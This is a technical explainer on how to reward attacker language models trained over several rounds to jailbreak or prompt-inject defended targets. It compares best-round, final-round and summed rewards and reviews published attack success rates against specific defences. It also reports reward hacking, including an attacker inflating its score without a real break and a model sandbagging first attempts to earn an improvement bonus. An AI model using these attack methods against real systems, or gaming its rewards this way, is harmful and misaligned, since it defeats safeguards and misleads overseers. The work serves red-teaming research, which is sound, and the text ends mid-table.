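# Rewarding the best round instead of the last when training red-team attackers

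## How an attacker model is trained over several rounds

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For language models, it mostly involves two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and meant to make the model do something the user never asked for.

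Human experts do this well, but they are slow and costly, which is one reason developers now train attackers such as OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). A cheap alternative is to replay a fixed list of known attacks against every new model, but such lists quickly become outdated. Developers can train against the listed attacks, and a defence that blocks them all may still fail against one that isn't on the list. Only 2% of the attacks in a standard static benchmark succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model its developers fine-tuned to resist injected instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran an automated search that adapted its attacks to the same model and succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Some of that gap arises because the search could make up to 800 tries at each scenario, though real attackers can also try repeatedly.

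Researchers who propose defences have started to test them this way. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) and *SecOPD* (2026), both about resisting prompt injection, train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker's strength matters a good deal. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while an adaptive one broke 6 within 25 queries. The defenders' resistance fell further when stronger models were used as attackers.

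### One session, step by step

Developers train one language model, the attacker, to find inputs that make another system, the target, misbehave. The target includes any defences around that system. At the start of each session, the attacker receives one goal, such as getting an email assistant to reveal a code it should keep private. The attacker writes an attack, the target responds, and a scorer, which may be a program or a judge model, gives the response a numerical score. The attacker reads the response and the score, then writes a revised attack. Each attempt, together with its response and score, is a round, and the session ends after a fixed number of rounds.

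Scorers vary a lot. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark with mechanical checks, one of which looks for a forbidden referral code in the target's draft reply. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked a language model a yes-or-no question about the response and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, a graded score like this separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which gives the attacker something to improve on. Nasr and colleagues similarly expected a pass-or-fail score to reduce their search attack to random guessing.

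Revising the attack between rounds helped considerably in the benchmark of Jain and colleagues. They set three frontier models against one another as attackers and targets on 21 scenarios, in 945 sessions of up to 15 rounds, and stopped each session at the first success. The attackers were ordinary models working from instructions, with no special training for the task. Depending on the target, they succeeded in the first round in 0 to 1% of sessions, and within 15 rounds in 7.9 to 16.8%. The cumulative success rate was still rising when the sessions ended at round 15.

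Part of that gap is an artefact of the benchmark, because its scenarios were revised so that successes could emerge over several rounds. A control experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence that access to earlier attempts helps. An attacker that could read its earlier attempts and the target's responses won 13 of 36 sessions, while one with the same 15 tries but no access to that history won none of 36.

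### Refinement rounds and conversation turns

Anyone designing a reward has to distinguish between two set-ups that are both called "multi-turn". In a refinement round, the attacker sends a revised attack to a fresh copy of the target, which has no record of the earlier failures. In a conversation turn, the attacker adds a message to a continuing dialogue, and the target answers with the whole dialogue in its context.

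The notation of *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of the conversational kind, makes the difference easy to see. Write $q_t$ for the attacker's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ for the target's response. Before turn $t$ the dialogue has a history

$$H_{t-1} = \{(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\},$$

and the target's response depends on $H_{t-1}$ as well as on $q_t$. With refinement rounds the same history exists, but only the attacker has it. The target's response depends on $q_t$ alone, plus whatever randomness goes into generating it.

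A low score means something different in a multi-turn dialogue than in a series of refinement rounds. Early messages in a dialogue need not achieve anything harmful, since they may only prepare for later ones, so a good attack can score low at turn two. In a refinement round, a low score means the attempt failed and is useful only for what the attacker can learn from it. A developer can also take the best refinement round out of its session and send that attack again by itself, whereas the best conversation turn usually works only after the earlier dialogue.

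The choice also changes how often attacks succeed. In another control by Jain and colleagues, with one attacker, three targets and three scenarios, the attacker won 31 of 54 sessions (57.4%) against fresh copies of the target. When the target kept the earlier exchanges in its context, the attacker won 17 of 54 (31.5%). With instructions rewritten to suit a continuing dialogue, it won 8 of 54 (14.8%). Success rates from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable, even when both are reported for 15 rounds.

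It is not always clear from a paper's terms which set-up it uses. Beutel and colleagues describe their training as a conversation, but only the attacker sees the earlier attacks and their results. It writes five attacks per goal, and the target receives each one separately. They wanted variety more than refinement. Each attack earns its own reward, for succeeding and for differing from the earlier ones, so there is no need to choose which of the five should count. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the turns are real conversation turns, and the attacker learns to succeed with a single message before it learns to work across a dialogue. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), a "round" is one whole cycle of generating attacks, scoring them and updating the attacker's weights.

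### From scores to a training update

Reinforcement learning trains a model from scores instead of from correct answers. The model produces an output, a scorer rates it, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rated outputs more probable. Deciding which scores count as high is difficult because it depends on the target, since a score of 0.4 is excellent against a target that nobody has broken but poor against one that every attack breaks.

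Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) settles this by comparison. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for training on mathematics problems. The established method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops the second model and uses the average score of several attempts at the same problem. For an attacker that works in sessions, the group is a set of $G$ sessions on one goal. Each session $i$ has a single reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

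$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose four sessions on one goal receive rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6. The update then makes the attacker's text from the fourth session more probable and its text from the first two less probable. *COPO* (2025) explains GRPO in similarly plain terms.

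Two mechanisms keep the update small. First, GRPO compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. The activation-consistency work uses a band from 0.8 to 1.2. Second, a separate penalty grows as the attacker drifts away from a reference model, usually the model it started from.

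The original method gives every token of an output the same advantage. Applying this rule unchanged to a session of five attacks would credit all five equally, including those that failed.

If every session in a group earns the same reward, every $R_i$ equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of GRPO. The problem is especially likely in red-teaming, because an untrained attacker fails in every session against a strong target, and a pass-or-fail scorer then gives every session a zero. Graded scores help, and so do auxiliary rewards like those in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which give the attacker some signal while real successes are still rare.

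The formula takes one number per session, but a five-round session produces five scores, and GRPO doesn't specify how to reduce them to one. If the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, a final-round reward uses the last score, 0.4, and a best-round reward uses the highest, 0.8.

Many GRPO attackers have no rounds, so the choice between rewarding the best round and rewarding the last doesn't arise. The attackers in *SecOPD* write ten separate candidates per test example, and an example counts as broken if any of the ten works. The activation-consistency researchers save the best attack so far on each training example and put it in the attacker's prompt the next time that example comes up, as a starting point to beat.

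### The best-of-five recipe

The method of refining an attack over several rounds and scoring it by the best one comes from an appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. For each sample, meaning one attack goal in one context, the attacker sends a candidate to the defended system and gets back the response and a score. It reflects on both and proposes a new candidate for the same sample. A session lasts five rounds, and its success is the best of the five scores. The researchers run 32 independent sessions per sample and apply GRPO across them, so the attacker makes 160 attempts on the target each time it trains on a sample.

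The attacker also started with advantages that most outsiders lack. It was a closed-source base model with no safety training, so it had no learned tendency to refuse to write attacks. For each defence, the researchers gave it the methodology section of the corresponding paper.

The scores differed by defence, but most were based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. If an attack makes the target's perplexity on a forbidden output very low, the target is close to producing that output.

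| Defence | What it does | Score given to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | Perplexity of the malicious target text, plus a safety score from the HarmBench classifier |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Same as for RPO |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | Perplexity of the target text |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | Perplexity of the target text |
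| Data Sentinel | Screens inputs with a secret key | Perplexity of the target text, plus 1.5 times the perplexity of the secret key in a second model |

The score for Data Sentinel has two parts because of how that defence works. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the key does not appear. A successful attack must therefore divert the target while the detector still repeats the key. Nasr and colleagues do not give the sign or scale of any of these sums. An attacker wants low perplexity, so they must have reversed it somewhere for a higher score to mean a better attack.

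### What the trained attacker achieved

The trained attacker reached a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. That rate is presumably the share of requests broken at least once. Against StruQ, the attacker succeeded in every case the researchers tested, although they also caught it raising its score there without a meaningful break. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the target do a different job from the one assigned, such as sorting spam instead of judging sentiment. It got past the detector every time, and the target did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model would. The researchers also used the trained attacker against RPO, alongside a gradient-based attack.

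In the Data Sentinel run, the attacker's simple proposals were all refused at first. Scores were uniformly low, so GRPO's group comparison had few differences to learn from. Midway through training, a few attempts got partly past the defence. The attacker quickly refined those, and its score jumped. On the other defences, the score rose more smoothly.

These results are narrower than the paper's headline claim that adaptive attacks broke 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. According to the paper's summary of its set-ups, only four of the 12 were attacked with reinforcement learning. The other eight faced an evolutionary search, in which a fixed language model rewrites promising attacks and no weights are trained, and a competition among human red-teamers. The search produced the 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign, the rates above 90% against three commercial and open detectors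 (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor), and the 71% against a fourth, PIGuard. The appendix also lists a reinforcement-learning score for MetaSecAlign, although the summary lists only search and human attacks for it. On the 29 scenarios where search and human attacks can be compared, the search broke 69% and the human competitors together broke all of them.

Nasr and colleagues describe the best-of-five rule in a single clause and give no reason for choosing it. They report no run that rewards the last score or the average of the five, and none that varies the number of rounds. They define a session's success as its best score and say that GRPO updates the attacker across sessions, so the best score is presumably the reward that GRPO receives, though they do not say so explicitly. They also do not say how they divide credit among the five rounds.

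The experiments show that an attacker trained with this recipe can break defences that look strong. This attacker also had no safety training, was given information about the defences in advance and could make 160 attempts per sample. Any of these could explain much of its success, and rewarding the final round might have worked just as well.

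## Choosing which round the reward should count

The likely reasons for rewarding the best of five rounds are fairly easy to reconstruct. Let a session have $T$ rounds with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_T$. The simplest ways to turn those scores into one session reward are to take the last, the best, the sum or the mean:

$$R_{\text{last}} = s_T, \qquad R_{\text{best}} = \max_{1 \le t \le T} s_t, \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

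The choice of round can change which of two sessions the attacker learns to imitate. In session A below, the attacker finds a strong attack in round two and then moves away from it. In session B, it improves slowly and never scores above 0.6.

| Session | Scores | Last | Best | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.46 |

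Only the best-round reward ranks session A above session B. If these two sessions made up a whole GRPO group, the ranking alone would determine their advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap between two rewards into +1 and −1. A final-round reward would then make the text of session A less probable, including the attack that scored 0.9.

The sum and the mean of the round rewards produce identical advantages when every session has the same number of rounds, because they differ only by the factor $T$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. The advantages differ when sessions can end early. Designers can also weight the rounds. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026), a paper on training a model to rewrite search queries, uses a weighted sum with larger weights on later rounds. Putting all the weight on the last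 round gives the final-round reward.

### The case for the best round

When the red-team attacker refines its attack over several rounds, nothing in round three can spoil the attack from round two. The developer still has that attack and can try it on the next model or train a defence against it. A real attacker also needs only one working attack and can throw away the rest.

The same argument came up earlier in drug discovery, where a program modifies a molecule step by step and only the best molecule along the way matters. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding the total or the end of an episode can miss an excellent molecule in the middle. In their example, a small grid of gold mines, one route collects 27.5 in total but its richest mine is worth 6, while another collects 26.8 and reaches a mine worth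 9. In ten runs of each method, the learner trained on the total always took the first route, and the learner trained on the maximum always took the second.

Their learning method doesn't carry over directly to language models, whose responses are partly random, because it compares the current reward with the *average* of what might come later. Suppose this round scores 0.5 and the next will score either 0 or 0.9, with equal probability. The expected best of the two is 0.7, but the method takes the larger of 0.5 and the average next score, 0.45, which gives 0.5. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) developed a version that also works in random environments. GRPO avoids the problem because it takes the maximum of scores that a session actually produced.

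Research on using language models to search for better programs also favours the maximum. The method in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) stores the best result so far, so a failed edit cannot lower it. The paper also warns that an update can raise the average reward while making a rare, exceptionally good result less likely. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reports that this does happen when a model is trained on expected reward. Average performance improves, but the best result levels off early because the model settles on safe solutions. The same problem could affect a red team looking for a single hole in a strong defence.

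A more extreme option is to train on something close to the maximum reward over many samples. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses an objective that moves towards this maximum as a parameter is raised. Setting the parameter too high early on made training unstable, and setting it too low later left almost no signal.

### What the other rewards encourage

Suppose the scorer gives only 0 or 1, and each round succeeds independently with probability 0.2. The expected final-round reward is 0.2. The expected best-round reward over five rounds is the chance of at least one success:

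$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

This comparison is a little unfair to the final-round reward, because it assumes that the attacker makes no use of a success. An attacker that can read its earlier attempts could explore for four rounds and resend any success in the fifth. Let $\rho$ be the rerun rate, meaning how often the same attack succeeds again on a fresh copy of the target. The expected final-round reward becomes

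$$(1 - 0.8^4)\,\rho + 0.8^4 \times 0.2.$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is again 0.67, exactly the best-round figure. With $\rho = 0.5$ it falls to about 0.38. So against a predictable target, a skilled attacker loses nothing here under a final-round reward. Resending also gives some evidence of whether the first success was a fluke, and the best-round reward gives the attacker no reason to find out. (A submitted-attack reward, which pays for one attack that the attacker hands in for a fresh test, builds that check in.)

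With graded scores, the final-round and best-round rewards differ in the last round, even for a skilled attacker. Suppose the attacker has one round left, an attack that has already scored 0.8 and reliably does so, and an untested idea that would score 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Under a final-round reward, the expected reward is 0.8 for resending the attack and 0.2 for trying the new idea. Under a best-round reward, resending still yields 0.8, but trying the new idea yields $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.84$ on average, because the earlier 0.8 still counts if the idea fails. An attacker trained on the final-round reward therefore learns to repeat what worked and stop exploring, at least at the end. Rewarding the sum or mean of the scores encourages this sooner, since every experiment after the first success gives up the 0.8 that a resend would have earned.

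GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, so the attacker learns only when sessions in a group receive different rewards. Suppose each group has 32 sessions of five rounds, as in the recipe of Nasr and colleagues, and the scorer is pass-or-fail. If each attack independently breaks a hard target 1% of the time, all 32 final rounds fail in about 72% of groups, and the attacker learns nothing from those goals under the last-round reward. All 160 rounds fail in only 20% of groups, so the best-round reward provides a signal more often. The last-round reward works better on an easy target that each attack breaks 80% of the time. Every session then contains a success in about 99% of groups, so the best-round reward gives almost no signal, while the final rounds still differ. This suggests using the best-round reward for hard targets, and graded scores or fewer rounds once success becomes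 common.

The strongest evidence against assuming that "best" is always best comes from outside red-teaming. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write and refine GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They judged each session by its fastest correct kernel, which is a best-round measure. During training they paid each round according to its own score and the later ones, with a discount $\gamma$ for delay, using either a sum or a maximum:

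$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} s_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = \max_{i \ge t}\, \gamma^{\,i-t} s_i.$$

Baronio and colleagues tried both the sum and the maximum with $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. The sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the best results over eight rounds, although it started lower in the first round. The maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ did better when there were fewer rounds. So the maximum did not produce the best model over eight rounds, even though it matched the evaluation. A likely reason is that the maximum ignores all scores but one, while the sum uses every score. These results cover only four settings on one coding task, and how they divided the reward among rounds may matter as much as the choice between sum and maximum. Still, a developer with enough compute for a second training run should probably try a discounted sum.

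### Stopping at the first success

Much of this disagreement disappears if a session stops as soon as an attack succeeds. With a pass-or-fail score, every round before the success scores 0 and the last scores 1, so the last score, the best score and the sum are all 1. If no attack succeeds, all three are 0. Only the mean differs, because a success in round $t$ earns $1/t$, which rewards earlier successes more.

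Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, trained an attacker called DialTree with a best-round reward, where each round is a conversation turn. The reward is 1 if a safety classifier rates any response above 0.5 for harmfulness, and 0 otherwise. Because the dialogue ends at the first success or after five turns, a final-round reward would have given the same values.

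The session limit still matters. When Guo and colleagues varied it from one turn to seven, success rates rose up to five turns but were lower at seven. They suspect that a single reward at the end of a long dialogue is too sparse to learn from. They also limit the number of queries at evaluation because a provider may block a client that triggers repeated safety violations. A simple best-round reward does not penalize failed attempts, even though they could get an attacker blocked from a live service.

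When scores are graded and a session ends as soon as a response reaches the success threshold, the final-round and best-round rewards are equal for successful sessions but can differ for failed ones. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025), first titled *RL-MTJail*, stops sessions this way and rewards the harmfulness of the final response. In a successful session, the last score is also the highest because all the earlier ones fell short of the threshold. But if the threshold is 0.9 and a failed three-turn session scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the final-round reward is 0.1 and the best-round reward is 0.7. The choice of reward therefore still matters against a strong target, where nearly every session fails and most of the early learning comes from such near misses.

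Stopping at the right time requires a scorer that runs during the attack. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this scorer and had the attacker decide when to stop, with a reward for the final response. The attacker could then make its best round the last one by stopping there, but plain GRPO failed within one or two updates. The attacker either always stopped after one message or never stopped, whatever the target had said. Feng and colleagues then trained the stopping decision separately, using the scorer to provide the correct answer at each turn. On a test where guessing scores 0.5, the accuracy of these decisions rose from 0.60 without the extra training to 0.92 with the most.

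### When the target remembers

The case for rewarding the best round is weaker in a continuing conversation, because the developer can't simply reuse the best message on its own. A target that has complied may also go back to refusing in later turns.

The SEMA-Auto experiments give an idea of how much this choice matters, because Feng and colleagues judged several attackers both by the last response and by whether any of the first ten was harmful. The figures below are averages over five targets on HarmBench. SEMA, the predecessor of SEMA-Auto, writes all its messages in advance. GOAT is an untrained attacker that works from instructions, and TRACE is the trained attacker from *Not All Turns Matter* (2026).

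| Attacker | When a session ends | Success at the last turn | Success at any of the first ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | After ten turns | 17.6% | 63.0% |
| SEMA | After seven turns | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| TRACE | When a judge model reports success, or after ten turns | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| SEMA-Auto | When the attacker decides, or after ten turns | 82.2% | 88.8% |

The gap between the last-turn and any-turn success rates is small for attackers that stop after a success and very large for GOAT, which always continues. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, GOAT's rate was 5.0% counting only the last turn and 66.7% counting any turn. Someone comparing published success rates could easily mistake this difference in counting for a difference in skill. As Feng and colleagues note, the any-turn rate favors attackers that run longer, because they get more chances to succeed.

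The any-turn count is still right for many purposes. A best-round reward makes sense in a conversation too when a response does harm as soon as it appears. If a model gives out dangerous instructions at turn three and refuses at turn ten, the user already has the instructions. Similarly, an agent that forwards a private email has already disclosed it, even if the agent later apologises.

To reproduce a success at turn four, the developer needs to store all the messages up to that turn, and the target may answer the early ones differently on a second run. *SEMA* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty. Its attacker writes a whole script that doesn't depend on the target's replies, and its reward is the score of the last response, so the developer can replay the script as a unit.

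In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations from an attacker that responds to the target. They took the conversations that succeeded against each of four models and replayed them on the other three. Between 41% and 67% succeeded, depending on the original model. This is encouraging for reusing successful conversations, but it is not a clean test of long ones, because the median success came at the first turn.

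The same attacker is also a rare example of an explicit best-round reward in a conversation. Apart from a component for correct formatting, the reward is

$$\max_{1 \le t \le T} \frac{s_t}{t},$$

so a success at turn three earns a third as much as the same success at turn one. Applied to the two example sessions, this gives 0.45 for A and 0.3 for B, and A still ranks first. Removing the division by $t$, which leaves a plain best-round reward, lowered the average success rate against one target from 93.0% to 90.4%. Feng and colleagues argue that the discount won't reduce the attacker to single messages, since a well-trained target refuses a direct first request. Yet 63% to 71% of their test goals, depending on the target, fell at the first turn, which is most of the successes. The discount can also produce odd rankings with graded scores. A clear success of 0.9 at turn three earns 0.3, less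 than a near miss of 0.35 at turn one.

PsychJail's average success rate was 87.3%, compared with 86.2% for TROJail, which rewards the final response. This difference is weak evidence for rewarding the best round, because the attackers differ in several other ways. TROJail also stops once an attack succeeds, so its final-round reward is nearly the same as a best-round reward would be.

In a conversation, unlike in refinement rounds, a failed message can also make later ones less effective. Xiong and colleagues inserted messages of varying harmfulness at the beginning or in the middle of existing conversations and measured the harmfulness of the final response. The most harmful insertions triggered refusals, and the final score fell well below that of the original conversations. A failed message leaves the best score unchanged if it comes after the best response, but an earlier one lowers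 the scores of the responses that follow. A best-round reward reflects this because the conversation's highest score is lower, but the attacker has to work out from a single number which message was responsible.

Harm can build up over a conversation even when no single response is harmful by itself. A scorer that looks at each response alone misses this, whether the reward counts the best response or the last. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) has a judge model score every turn from 0 to 100 for the harmful progress made so far, and rewards the attacker for increases in that score. If such a score never falls, its last value is also its highest and the increases add up to the same total, so it doesn't matter whether the reward counts the last round or the best.

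### When the last output is what the user gets

Rewarding the final round is the natural choice for a model that revises its own work and delivers the result, because the user receives the last version even if an earlier draft was better.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart from an image, look at the chart its code draws, and revise the code once. With scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two attempts, their general reward was

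$$R = s_2 + \gamma s_1 + \eta \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_2 > s_1],$$

where the last term is a bonus for improving. Setting $\gamma$ and $\eta$ to zero leaves a final-round reward. They also compared two training plans. In the simple plan, the model learned both attempts together from the start. In the two-stage plan, it first practised only the revision, with all the sessions in a group sharing one first attempt, and then learned both.

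| Training plan | $\gamma$ | $\eta$ | First-attempt score | Final score | Revisions that repeat the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
| Simple | 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
| Simple | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6% |
| Two-stage | 0 | 0 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6% |
| Two-stage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 81.1% |

The two-stage plan with only the last attempt rewarded produced the best final score, 86.0. Under the simple plan, the same reward gave the worst result of the three, and nearly half the revisions just repeated the first attempt. Tang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the model's weakness at revising. Its changes made working charts worse on average, so repeating was safer. A final-round reward encourages this habit of repeating what worked, but the habit seems to fade once the model has learned to make useful revisions. An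 attacker with weak refinement skills might also start repeating its earlier attempts.

Adding the improvement bonus alone had a worse side effect, because the model learned to write bad first attempts on purpose so that the second would count as an improvement. A bonus for attackers that improve from round to round is likely to produce the same behavior.

None of the experiment's settings rewarded the better of the two attempts, so it doesn't show that rewarding the last round works better than rewarding the best one. Rewarding the better attempt would be awkward for this task anyway, because the chart score compares the model's code with the original code. An ordinary user doesn't have the original, so nobody could pick out the better attempt after delivery. A red team usually can, because it still has its scorer when the session ends. Rewarding the best round suits red-teaming for this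 reason, more than because of anything about attacking itself.

### Which reward suits which conditions

| Reward | Conditions that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Best round | The target starts fresh each round, the developer can save and rerun any attack, one success is enough, and successes are rare | Gives little signal once nearly every session succeeds, and no reason to repeat a success |
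| Best round, discounted for delay | Harm occurs as soon as a response appears, and extra turns are costly or risk a block | Can rank an early near miss above a later success |
| Last round | The user receives only the last output, or the attack is a complete script that the developer will replay as a whole | Discourages experiments at the end and wastes earlier successes that the attacker fails to repeat |
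| Sum or mean | The developer wants several good attacks per session, or the best-round reward gives too little signal over many rounds | Can rank steady mediocrity above one strong attack |
| Last or best, with a stop at the first success | The scorer gives only pass or fail and runs during the attack | Ends the session before the attacker can find a stronger attack |

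## Matching the reward to a best-of-N evaluation

Evaluating an attacker, like rewarding one, requires reducing many attempts to a single number. Evaluators often use best-of-N, which counts only the best of N attempts at each goal. A best-round reward over five rounds matches a best-of-five test exactly. But published tests allow 10, 100 or 200 attempts, and the recipe of Nasr and colleagues uses 160 attempts at each sample during training. With that many attempts, an attacker with a higher training reward can be weaker than one with a lower reward.

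### Three ways to count successes

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of two goals, and succeeds 50 times on one and never on the other. Its attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 25%. Its ASR per goal within 100 attempts is 50%, because it broke one of the two goals. The number of attempts it needs to break a goal for the first time is called queries to first success, and it averages about two on the goal it can break. Another attacker might succeed 25 times on each goal. Its ASR per attempt is also 25%, but its ASR per goal is 100%.

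For a single goal, a simple formula connects the two rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.05$, this gives 40% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

When $p$ is an average over goals that are not equally hard, the formula overestimates success for any $N$ above one. The attacker that never breaks one of its two goals averages 25% per attempt. With $p = 0.25$, the formula predicts near-certain success within 100 attempts, but the true figure is 50%.

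In practice an evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has only a set of stored attempts. Suppose $k$ of $M$ attempts at a goal succeeded. There are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to pick $N$ of them, and $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of those picks contain only failures, so a random pick contains a success with probability

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

With two successes in ten attempts and $N = 5$, this gives 78%. Estimating $p$ as 2/10 and using the simpler formula gives 67%, because that method underestimates on average. The evaluator then averages the result over goals. When $N = M$, each goal counts as 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky success can change the result. Storing several times $N$ attempts makes the estimate steadier.

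The same stored attempts give the expected number of queries to first success, $(M+1)/(k+1)$. This number is defined only for goals with at least one success, so a defence that holds on 99 goals and fails immediately on the hundredth can look very easy to break.

### A test with 100 attempts per goal

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, used all three measures to study how defences hold up against repeated attempts. For each combination of attack, target and defence, they made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench goals, and a judge model graded the 10,000 responses. The targets were four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

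One attack randomly distorts the characters of a request on each attempt. The other restates the request as a programming task and sends the same text every time, so its results vary only because of randomness in the target or its defence. Neither attack uses the results of earlier attempts. The main defence in the study, SAGE, prompts the target to assess each request before answering it. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

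| Defence | Attack | Success per attempt | Goals broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Character noise | 11.3% | 89% |
| None | Programming task | 50.0% | 95% |
| SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the input and takes a vote | Programming task | 32.6% | 93% |
| SAGE | Programming task | 4.7% | 67% |

Without a defence, the programming attack and character noise broke similar numbers of goals, but the programming attack needed far fewer queries. Across three targets, it needed a median of fewer than two queries to succeed, while character noise needed between 11 and 25. The SemanticSmooth defence cut success per attempt by a third but prevented only two goals in 100 from being broken. It mostly makes each attempt less reliable, which gives little protection against an attacker who can try again.

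The attack succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts against SAGE, but with 100 tries per goal it broke 67% of the goals. A large number of attempts isn't enough by itself, since character noise broke only 3% of goals under SAGE with the same 100 tries. The 67% needs some care, because only 24 of the 100 goals produced a response with operationally useful detail.

A comparison on Gemma-2-9B shows that the success rate per attempt can be a poor guide to the outcome of repeated attacks. SAGE stopped 99.8% of the programming attacks, and LlamaGuard-3, a separate classifier that screens requests, stopped 95.6%. Within 100 attempts, attacks achieved 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. If every attack that got through succeeded, SAGE allowed about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts and the classifier about 440, but the classifier's were concentrated on its 10 lost goals. The roughly twentyfold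 gap per attempt therefore disappears when goals are counted, and the difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank the defences.

Zhang and colleagues also found a mistake in their own pipeline that others could easily make. They first ran the target with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its responses. The programming attack always sends the same text, so its 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, apart from small numerical differences in how the server processed them. Reading the stored responses didn't reveal the problem because each one was genuine. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

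To catch this mistake, they recommend counting the distinct responses for each goal, dividing by $N$ and taking the median over goals. After the repair, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments. A low value should prompt a check but doesn't always indicate an error, because a classifier that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

Even distinct responses don't guarantee distinct tests of a defence. A deterministic classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, so sending 100 copies tests it only once. Against LlamaGuard-3 on Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed programming text broke 13 goals, and paraphrasing the request inside it each time raised this to 57. Under SAGE, the same change made no clear difference (67 goals broken before, 74 after).

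A trained attacker can have a similar problem if training makes its outputs more alike. Thirty-two sessions that all open with nearly the same attack are worth much less than 32 different attempts. A developer should therefore count distinct attacks as well as distinct responses.

### When the average session misleads

Training with a best-round reward raises the average of the sessions' best scores, which is different from raising the best score among all 160 attempts in a group of 32 sessions. A red team that needs only one success per goal gains nothing from additional successful sessions, but each one still raises the average.

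Consider two policies, meaning two versions of the attacker's weights. Policy 1 succeeds in every session on half of the goals and never on the rest. Policy 2 succeeds in 10% of sessions on every goal. The average session reward is 0.5 for policy 1 and 0.1 for policy 2, so training on the average favours policy 1. With sessions independent of one another, the share of goals broken is:

| Sessions per goal | Attempts per goal | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
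|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 30 | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | 35 | 50% | 52% |
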